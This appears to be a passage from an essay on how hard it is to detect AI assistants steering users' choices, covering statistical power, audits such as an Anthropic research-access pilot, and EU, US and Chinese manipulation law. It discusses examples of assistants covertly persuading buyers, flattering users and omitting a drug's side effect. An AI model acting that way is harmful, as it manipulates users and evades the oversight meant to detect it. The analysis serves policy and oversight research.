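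None of these studies involved steering, and a programmer who misjudges his speed might still notice an assistant pushing him towards one supplier. But the studies undermine a common defence of soft influence, that people can tell from experience whether an assistant is good for them. To tell, they would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the assistant, which they never observe.

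### How many choices it takes

Tom could try to measure the steering instead of relying on his impressions. Suppose he often chooses between two options, and using his assistant raises his chance of picking the one it favours from 50% to 52%. Before each choice, he flips a coin to decide whether to use the assistant, then records which option he picks.

If he makes *n* choices each way, chance alone will make the two percentages differ, typically by about √(0.5/*n*). For 150 choices each way, that is 5.8 percentage points, so he couldn't see a real difference of 2. Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no effect (5% significance) and finds a real effect 80% of the time (80% power). The real shift, δ, then has to be about 2.8 times as large as the typical chance difference, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84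 for the power. Rearranging gives

*n* ≈ 2.8² × 0.5/δ² = 3.92/δ²

For a shift of 2 points, δ is 0.02 and Tom needs 9,800 choices each way. At ten a day, this would take him more than five years.

| Shift from 50% | Choices needed each way |
|---|---|
| 16 points | about 150 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1.4 points | about 20,000 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of choices needed to detect it. The last row is the average effect DellaVigna and Linos found for American nudge units. To detect a difference of about 10 points, Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people in each group, which is close to the figure in the table.

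Strong steering is much easier to find. If we adjust the calculation for a starting rate of 22.4%, someone would need about 22 books bought each way to detect the persuading chatbot, and about 100 to detect the one that hid its aim. She would also need a list of the sponsored titles, because the test works only for someone who already knows, or correctly guesses, which way the steering goes.

In practice, Tom would find steering harder to detect than the calculation suggests. Few people flip a coin to decide whether to ask for advice. He would probably use the assistant for harder choices and make the easy ones alone, so the two sets of choices would differ even without steering. A hypernudge's methods might also change several times before he had finished counting.

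Even users who tested their assistant carefully would produce some misleading reports. Suppose a million users each compare one set of 150 choices with another. If the assistant isn't steering them, about 50,000 will find a significant difference by chance, half in each direction. If it shifts everyone's choices by 2 percentage points, about 64,000 will find one. A journalist who interviewed a few dozen of these people couldn't tell the two situations apart. Someone with all the results could tell immediately, because about 53,000 people would report a push towards the option the assistant promotes and only about 11,000 a push away from it.

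### What institutions can see

An institution can detect steering that its individual members would miss, because it can pool their choices. With one choice from each of 20,000 users, a company could detect, in an afternoon's work, a shift of 2 percentage points, provided that a randomly selected half had used a version that didn't steer. Companies that run popular assistants have the data for this, but most outsiders don't. A pollster who compared 500 users with 500 others would reliably detect only shifts of about 9 points or more.

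Some important shifts are too small for any survey to detect. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". About seven million people vote there in a presidential election, so this is a shift of roughly 0.3 percentage points. By the formula above, detecting it would take nearly half a million voters in each group. Only an organisation with access to the assistant's records could hope to detect it, and it would also have to learn how people voted.

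Size isn't enough without a fair comparison, because people who use an assistant tend to differ from people who don't in age, income and much else. A gap between the two groups may therefore have little to do with the assistant. Random assignment solves this problem, but it requires some people to go without the assistant.

### A system that everyone uses

METR's second trial lost participants and tasks because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants could submit their own tasks, and a coin flip again decided whether they could use AI on each one. More programmers refused to take part than in the first trial because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an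 hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The missing people and tasks were the ones for which AI made the most difference, which made them the most important to measure.

A society that relied on one assistant for advice would struggle to measure how the assistant affected people, because it would lack a representative group of non-users for comparison. The few people who refused to use it would be unusual, and those who volunteered to go without it for a year would be people who didn't need it much.

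Researchers could instead compare people with their earlier selves. Before seeing any answers from a biased AI, participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* judged 150 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, which gave a baseline. But people also changed without AI. They chose one answer 52.2% of the time at first and 49.2% in later rounds. This drift of 3 percentage points from practice alone is larger than the steering Tom was looking for. Over ten years, people change for many more reasons, and anyone who grew up with the assistant would have no earlier self from before they used it.

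The better option is to vary the system itself. If half of the city's residents had a version that put favourable tram news first, and half had one that put critical news first, the gap between their votes would show how strongly the ordering affected people. Nobody would have to go without an assistant or agree on what a neutral one looks like. Only the system's owner could run this trial, or someone whom the owner let in. (Whether the law should require such access is a question for the next section.)

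A trial that gives two groups different versions of an assistant would underestimate its influence, because people talk to each other. If people in one group pass on half of the assistant's effect on them to the other group, the gap between the groups shrinks by half, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. In the extreme case, everyone ends up with the same opinion and the trial finds no difference between the groups, although the assistant may have created that opinion.

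### A system that pleases its users

Courts, regulators and newspapers mostly learn of a problem when somebody complains, and people would rarely complain about a system they like. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". In the book experiment, people rated the chatbots above the search page, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking the dollar.

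Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion produced genuine conviction. That seems fair, since most people who had kept their book still kept it after the researchers explained what had happened. It also means satisfaction can't be used to detect steering. Someone who looked only at reviews, returns and refunds would have found nothing odd about a chatbot that had redirected more than a third of its customers.

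Sudden changes are easier to notice than gradual ones. The flattering GPT-4o update became obvious within days, partly because users could compare it with the model they had been using the week before. If a system changed just as much over three years, users would have no such contrast, and their own values might have changed along with it.

An assistant that steered people for their own good would be even harder to detect, because most institutions look for harm. A pensions regulator, for example, would see savings going up, and might find the steering only if it checked how much people's decisions depended on the assistant, regardless of the results.

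A study would also have to look beyond averages. Suppose 10,000 people are wondering whether to change jobs, and an assistant steers each of them towards the option it rates as better. Half become two percentage points more likely to move, and the other half two points less likely. The total number who change jobs stays the same, so a study of the labour market would find no effect. To detect the influence, researchers would need to know which option the assistant rated as better for each person, including people in a comparison group who never received its advice. They could then compare how often people took that option with and without the assistant. Nobody outside the company could do this from public statistics, because those ratings appear only in the company's records.

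## Ways to keep guidance from becoming control

If most people wouldn't notice an assistant steering them, safeguards can't depend on their complaints. Safeguards also have to work when people have nothing to complain about. Many proposals would restrain a company that exploits its users but have little effect on an assistant that steers people towards what is good for them.

### Publicity

Thaler and Sunstein's own safeguard is the *publicity principle*, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. In their 2008 book, they argue that anyone who steers people should use only methods they would be able and willing to defend openly. They therefore reject subliminal messages, even for good causes.

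The principle works well against self-serving steering. The retirement provider that enrolled employees in plans that didn't suit them could hardly announce its policy. The principle would also rule out some well-meaning steering. If the restaurant owner knew about the picture that shamed a man into eating salad, she would probably give it up rather than have to defend it to him. But the principle does little to restrain someone who sincerely believes the steering is right. A developer who thinks the tram would improve people's health might happily explain on television why its assistant puts the favourable news first, but the explanation would not give voters any way to stop it.

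Luc Bovens distinguishes disclosing a *type* of nudge from disclosing each instance, or *token*. A cafeteria discloses the type if it announces that it arranges food to encourage healthy eating. Bovens thinks a watchful person should also be able to recognise each instance. This second requirement adds little in a cafeteria, where anyone can see where the fruit is, but much more for a hypernudge. A general disclosure such as "We personalise reminders to help people exercise" would cover the message about Maya's sister, but also one about her father's heart attack.

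An assistant could disclose each nudge in a log. An entry for Maya might read "this wording has got you out on 9 evenings in 20, and a plain reminder on 3 in 20", which would be informative even if nobody knew why the wording worked. But at 50 choices a day, the log would have about 18,000 entries a year. Maya wouldn't read them, and reading them might not help her much, since labels and warnings often fail to reduce an AI's influence. The logs would be more useful to a researcher who could search thousands of volunteers' entries for patterns, as long as someone outside the company could check that the entries were true.

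### Leaving more of the choice to the user

An employer can avoid defaults by using *active choosing*, which means requiring everyone to pick an option. In the retirement example, the engine that served employees put 92 out of 100 in the right plan, and the one that served the provider put 28 there. Suppose that 75 would choose correctly if they had to choose for themselves. Active choosing then costs 17 correct placements if the engine is honest and gains 47 if it isn't. If the probability of a self-serving engine is *s*, the expected number in the right plan under the default is

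92(1 − *s*) + 28*s* = 92 − 64*s*

This is below 75 when *s* is above 17/64, or about 27%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for active choosing depends on distrust. If people knew the engine was accurate and well-meaning, the remaining reason to make them choose would be that choosing is valuable in itself. Active choosing also doesn't stop a self-serving assistant from steering people in other ways, since someone who has to tick a box may still ask it which one to tick.

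An assistant could also offer a *boost*, which improves the person's own skill at deciding. Suppose Ruth reads in an advertisement that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by 25%. Her assistant could teach her to ask what the risk is without the drug. If 8 in 1,000 people like her have a stroke each year, the drug reduces that to 6, which is 2 fewer strokes per 1,000 people. She can ask the same question about the next drug and about the assistant's own claims, so a boost gives her some protection even against whoever provides it. But asking it would not have revealed the dry cough the assistant left out, because she had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

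People can also set up nudges for themselves. Ruth might tell her assistant to hide food delivery apps after nine in the evening. This answers the main complaint about benevolent steering, because she chose the plan herself. Consent also matters in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. In the Commission's view, an AI that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language isn't manipulative if it operates openly and its users freely agree.

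A self-serving assistant could be the one to propose the plan, though, perhaps by offering to "protect" Ruth's savings with extra steps before she can leave a fund run by the assistant's owner. An honest assistant might keep enforcing a rule she no longer wants. It would help if she wrote the rule in her own words, could cancel it at a day's notice, and had to renew it every six months. The expiry date would also be a default, but if she did nothing, it would reduce the steering.

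An assistant can also answer the factual part of a question and leave the question of values to the user, without giving its opinion of how they should live. Elena's choice between a demanding job and a quieter life depended on how much weight she gave her career. Her assistant could have told her that the demanding job is the better choice if her career counts for more than about 54% of the total weight, and asked whether it matters that much to her.

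But the assistant's values could still affect the choice through the scores. If it had given the demanding job 0 for leisure instead of 2, the threshold would have been 60%. Someone who gave career a weight of 57% would then have chosen the quieter life and believed she had decided for herself. An assistant could do this on purpose to serve its own interests, or by accident if it misjudged how tiring the job would be. Letting users see and change the scores would reduce the problem.

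*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a design for AI in headsets and smart glasses. The AI's support fades as the user's skill grows, and the user can contest or override what it does. The design is meant to keep people in charge of their choices, but it still relies partly on nudges. For example, one of its tools is a calendar that highlights recovery weeks and asks for confirmation before the user cancels a rest day.

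*Self++* makes a proposal but does not report a trial of it. The closest experimental evidence comes from the maths chatbot that gave hints and from Buçinca and colleagues' study of recommended exercises. Neither experiment tested choices that depended mainly on the participants' own values.

### Rivals, portable data and practice

A company that visibly overcharges should lose customers to competitors, but competition works less well when people like what is bad for them. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the sycophantic AI, so companies competing for such users would have a reason to flatter them more. Rivals still matter to a user who may never want to leave her well-meaning assistant, because being able to leave limits what its owner could do to her later. The argument about domination is concerned with that power.

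Rival assistants can also provide second opinions. Suppose two assistants each leave out an important drawback in 20% of their answers, whether for selfish or kind reasons. If their omissions are independent, both will leave it out 4% of the time. If the omissions have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the companies trained them on similar material, the figure is 12%. If they always leave it out together, the figure is 20% and the second opinion doesn't help.

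A new assistant would have no information about Ruth, while the old one has ten years of her history. A right to transfer her data would make it easier to leave, but not all of the data should transfer automatically. Maya's record contains her walks, her instructions, and the finding that messages about her sister influence her. A new provider that received everything would gain the old one's influence over her. She should be able to transfer the facts and instructions, and to see and delete what the system has inferred about her weaknesses.

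The option to stop using an AI is of little use to someone who can no longer decide for herself. Regular practice without the AI protects people equally whether or not the assistant is honest, and it is one of the few safeguards against dependence on good advice. People lose some accuracy when they practise, as in Owen's case, but they can limit the harm by practising on choices they can easily reverse.

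### Outside audits

Outsiders need the company's records to find out whether an assistant is shifting millions of choices in one direction, which none of these measures would reveal. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot that gave researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR limited access. They wrote their own questions about how people use Claude. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations held in April and May 2026, while METR studied programming.

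Claude read each conversation and answered the researchers' questions about it, such as whether the assistant ever pushed back on the user. Software then grouped similar answers, and the researchers saw only a description of each group and the number of conversations in it.

The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. This is only mildly reassuring, since the tenant whose assistant drafted her letter had also set the direction. In Oxford's early results, warm replies from Claude were associated with more positive users, and refusals or disagreement with users pushing back. These correlations don't show whether the warmth affected the users or the users' mood affected Claude.

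The researchers were free to publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But the company chose the partners, ran the queries and had the final say on which data to share. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company edited or removed 1.9% of the groups of answers for Stanford, covering 4.28% of conversations, and 3.33% of those for Oxford, covering 3.85% of conversations. Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. The pilot left out business and API customers.

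Claude was also judging its own conversations, so its ratings might share any blind spot it had about how it steers people. Anthropic warns that the tool may also make the opposite error and describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The published accuracy figures cover questions about the topic of a conversation, not about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. The researchers could not easily check for either error because nobody could read the conversations.

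Privacy protections also limit what an audit can find. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, which would be about 42 in a sample of 250,000. The tool drops or merges groups that are too small. Outside privacy testers failed to identify any user, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which would make rare problems harder to see.

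The pilot could show what people and Claude did in a conversation, but not whether Claude had changed anyone's choices. Each study drew a separate random sample, so the researchers couldn't follow the same person over time. They also didn't randomly assign a comparison group to a different version of the assistant.

There is a good case for a law requiring such comparisons for assistants with very many users, with an outside body choosing the questions. This is the only safeguard discussed here that would reliably detect benevolent steering across a population. The law would need to limit the experiments to harmless variations and protect people's conversations. Some users would object to being test subjects, as many did after Facebook altered people's feeds in 2012, but companies already test versions of their products on users for their own purposes.

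### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation has four conditions, and all of them must hold. Here is how it would apply to the assistant that left out the cough when Ruth asked about the drug:

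1. **Someone markets or uses an AI system.** This condition is met.
2. **The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** The omission plausibly counts, since accurate information can still mislead. The European Commission adds that nobody has to intend the technique, so one that the system picked up in training counts too.
3. **The technique materially distorts the person's behaviour.** It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides differently. An informed decision requires knowing the risks of each option, so this condition is met if the cough would have put Ruth off.
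4. **The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, to her or to others.** Ruth has a lower risk of stroke and at worst a dry cough. This condition is not met, so the ban does not apply.

The Commission reaches the same result in its own example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The chatbot is allowed because the discomfort of quitting is "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health". This reasoning depends on the health benefit, not on users' consent, although the example is easier to accept because people who use a therapeutic chatbot have presumably asked for help.

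One purpose of the ban, according to the guidelines, is to protect autonomy, but the main harms they list are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Manipulation is therefore not enough to trigger the ban unless it also leads to some other serious harm. Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle is stricter here, because it would rule out the chatbot if its maker were unwilling to defend the method openly.

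The ban's other conditions exclude further kinds of soft control. Ruth's honest assistant does not meet the second condition, however dependent she becomes, because it uses no manipulative technique. The assistant that moved 1.4% of its users towards the tram would probably not meet the third, because the Commission requires a substantial impact on behaviour. A companion app that manipulated people into serious dependence could still be banned, because the Commission counts long-lasting harm as a reason to find harm significant.

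The guidelines aren't binding, and a court might read the Act differently. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that they rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* says the bans cover non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so neither concerns steering.

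### Other laws

EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy, so a benevolent motive is no defence. But it covers only commercial decisions, while the AI Act covers any decision.

| Decision | Significant harm is likely | The person is better off |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, such as which phone to buy | AI Act and consumer law | Consumer law |
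| Personal, such as whether to make up with a sister | AI Act | Neither |

The bottom right cell contains much of what a well-meaning assistant would do.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, fills only part of the gap. It forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not harm results. But the law defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, such as a social network or marketplace, so a private conversation with an assistant will often fall outside it.

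The Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that it would ban pre-ticked boxes and let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* adds that people who shop with AI agents would get clearer rights. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to any of it.

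Critics object to the off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users, and the Social Democrats in the Parliament want addictive features to stay off until a user asks for them. The evidence on defaults supports the critics. If people rarely change a pension plan that affects their income for decades, most are unlikely to look for a switch in an app's settings.

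American state laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with crises and with making sure people know they are talking to a machine, so an assistant could comply and still steer everything its user does. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break. New York requires companion apps to remind people during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human.

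China's rules on human-like AI services have applied since 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed managed dependence more directly. Under the draft, providers could not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, and companion services could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. The rule against obstruction would cover apps whose messages beg people to stay. Because the other rule refers to design goals, it might not cover dependence that results from good advice or from training on users' approval.

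### What the safeguards cost

Many safeguards add friction, which is hardest on people who already find choosing difficult. Suppose employees have to pick their own retirement plan. Half are confident and choose correctly 90% of the time, while the other half do so 60% of the time, for an average of 75%. Compared with an honest AI system that puts 92% of each group in the right plan, the success rate falls by 2 percentage points for the confident employees and 32 for the others.

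People who struggle with choices also have the most to lose from a dishonest engine. Of the 80 employees who were unlikely to check, the careful provider in the earlier example put only 8 in the right plan. So it isn't obvious whether friction helps or harms these people unless we know whom the engine serves. An audit that showed whom it serves would help them more than another confirmation screen.

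Banning all steering would be impossible, because an assistant has to put something first. A ban on defaults could work, but it would forbid useful ones such as automatic enrolment in pensions and the yearly check-up that Ruth's assistant books for her. A ban on pre-ticked boxes in online shops is much easier to justify, since the seller gains when customers overlook them and a customer who wants the extra item can tick the box.

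A narrower rule for assistants could forbid particular methods, whether or not the person benefits. It might bar an assistant from leaving out a drawback because mentioning it could change the user's mind, or from timing messages for when she is too tired to resist. It could make exceptions for emergencies and for steering that users set up themselves. Such a rule would allow the check-up but forbid the answer that hid the cough.

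Telling people about the cough would also have a downside. Suppose 1,000 people like Ruth ask about the drug and 100 refuse it after hearing about the cough. If the drug prevents 2 strokes a year per 1,000 people, those refusals would lead to about one extra stroke every five years. The assistant could try to reduce refusals by explaining why the cough is worth putting up with, but some people would still refuse.
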